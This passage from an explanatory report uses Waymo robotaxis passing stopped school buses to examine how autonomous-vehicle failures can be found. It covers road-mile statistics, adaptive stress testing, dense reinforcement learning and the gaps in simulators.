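None of the published violation counts is adjusted for miles driven or stopped buses met. If a company records ten violations before a repair and ten after it, but its cars met twice as many stopped buses in the second period, the failure rate has halved. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025) how often each of its vehicles had met a stopped school bus. Dividing the violation counts by the number of those encounters would give failure rates.

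It would also help to test Waymo's claim, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Cameras in Austin record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 violations in roughly that time are about 0.7% of the total. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses.

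#### Whether a neural network was at fault

Waymo has not said that a neural network caused the failures, and neither has NHTSA or the NTSB. Driving software often uses neural networks to predict what other road users will do, so the change in August may have involved one. But the decision to move on could equally have come from a rule that an engineer wrote, and the repair could have been a new rule. If so, the repair was more like an ordinary software correction than the repairs to network weights described earlier. Finding the remaining failures is about equally hard in either case, because the developer still has to search through road scenes.

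### Why road miles alone are not enough

The simplest search is to drive and wait for something to go wrong. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how long this takes. Human drivers in the United States had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse requires

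3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because the cars would have to cause about 96 deaths first.

The same arithmetic works for school buses. Waymo received 12 citations in about 14 million miles, or one every 1.2 million miles. For a 95% chance of at least one such incident, the cars would have to drive three times that distance. The table compares RAND's imaginary fleet with Waymo's mileage in autumn 2025.

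| Purpose | Miles needed | RAND's 100 cars | Waymo at 2 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| See one cited bus violation | 3.6 million | 60 days | about 13 days |
| Show that the death rate is no higher than for human drivers | 275 million | 12.5 years | 2.6 years |
| Estimate the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 85 years |

The first two rows may be less manageable for Waymo's fleet than they look, because the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and so the same driving conditions and software throughout. The release that caused the bus problem was in wide use for only about seven weeks before Waymo began replacing it. Miles driven with earlier versions would not have revealed the problem, because those versions did not have it.

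The first row also shows why the failure appeared in public. A test fleet of 100 cars could have driven the August software for two months and still had a 5% chance of missing the failure. Few companies would delay every release that long. Most of those miles would include no school bus, so a tester who suspects a problem with buses would do better to stage encounters with them on a test track or in a simulator.

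### Searching in a simulator

A simulator lets the tester put a stopped bus in every run. Failures are easy to judge because the simulator tracks exactly when the stop arm is out and where the car is. Choosing what else should happen in each run is harder. DeepXplore searched for single pictures that made driving networks give different outputs, but the bus failure depends on how a scene develops over several seconds.

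#### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Researchers first developed it for ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search controls the pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors.

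Let sₜ be the state of the simulation at step t, and aₜ the disturbance that the search chooses, such as a pedestrian speeding up. The search tries to maximise

Σₜ ln P(aₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

The search learns by trial and error. A run without a failure receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the car came close to one, so the search can improve before it has found any failures. Because the score uses logarithms of probabilities, more probable events score higher. A collision that needs one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9, while one that needs three disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 5, scores −4.8, so the search ranks the second higher.

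For school buses, the disturbances could include a car pulling up behind, the bus rolling forward slightly, or an error in predicting where the bus is about to go. The failure would be any movement past the bus while its stop arm is out. Such a search might well have found the August problem, which needed only a wrong prediction at a bad moment. But the method looks for the most likely failure and may keep finding versions of the same one, as the Go attackers kept returning to loops. It also does not measure how often failures happen.

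#### Making dangerous moments more common

Feng, Sun and colleagues estimated the crash rate itself in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulator, the surrounding cars normally behave like the human drivers in recorded traffic. A trained network controls when one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in sharply. The researchers correct for the added danger by importance sampling, as Wu and Hilton did with language models.

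Training such a network is difficult because it can learn nothing about crashes from almost every moment of driving. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the network learned only from situations where its choice could matter. They also tested a real car on two test tracks while software fed it simulated traffic.

They report that their method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving in the same environment. The same speed-up would reduce the 275 million miles in RAND's first calculation to between 2,750 and 275,000. It might not apply there, because it depends on how rare the dangerous events are and how well the network has learned to produce them.

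Both studies looked for collisions, but none of the 12 cited incidents in Waymo's recall report involved one, so a search that counted only collisions would have missed them all. Before the search can look for cars that pass stopped school buses, the developer has to add that violation to the failure test, along with every other traffic violation a car can commit without hitting anything.

### Failures that the simulator leaves out

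A faster simulator does not help with events it cannot produce. Suppose a third of all illegal bus passes happen because a remote assistant gives a wrong answer, but the simulator assumes that every answer is right. Running the simulator 100,000 times faster could help the developer find and repair every failure in it sooner, but that third of illegal passes would still happen on the road.

A simulator has to include mistakes like the remote assistant's in January 2026, and it also has to include the bus itself. Waymo said that month that it had worked with the Austin district to record various light patterns and conditions. If it did not have those recordings before, its simulated buses may have looked different from some of the real ones. Waymo validated its update before installing it in November, but its recall report does not explain how, so it is unclear whether the later failures did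 not occur in a simulator or nobody used one to look for them.

The same scene can also end differently in different simulators, for instance because they calculate the car's movements differently. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) test lane-keeping systems in more than one simulator and give priority to scenes that cause a failure in each. This is a sensible way to avoid spending time on failures that exist only in one simulator. But it doesn't help when the simulators all omit the same thing, and it may discard a real failure that only one of them models correctly.

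A developer can measure part of the gap by recreating real incidents. For each recorded violation, the developer sets up the same scene in simulation, runs the software version that the car had that day, and checks whether the simulated car also passes the bus. If it doesn't, that suggests the simulation lacks something, such as a light pattern or a remote assistant's answer. Full agreement on a few incidents is weak evidence. If a simulator reproduced all eight of the violations that Austin and Atlanta added between late November 2025 and the end of January 2026, it could still miss up to 31% of such failures, at the 95% confidence level.
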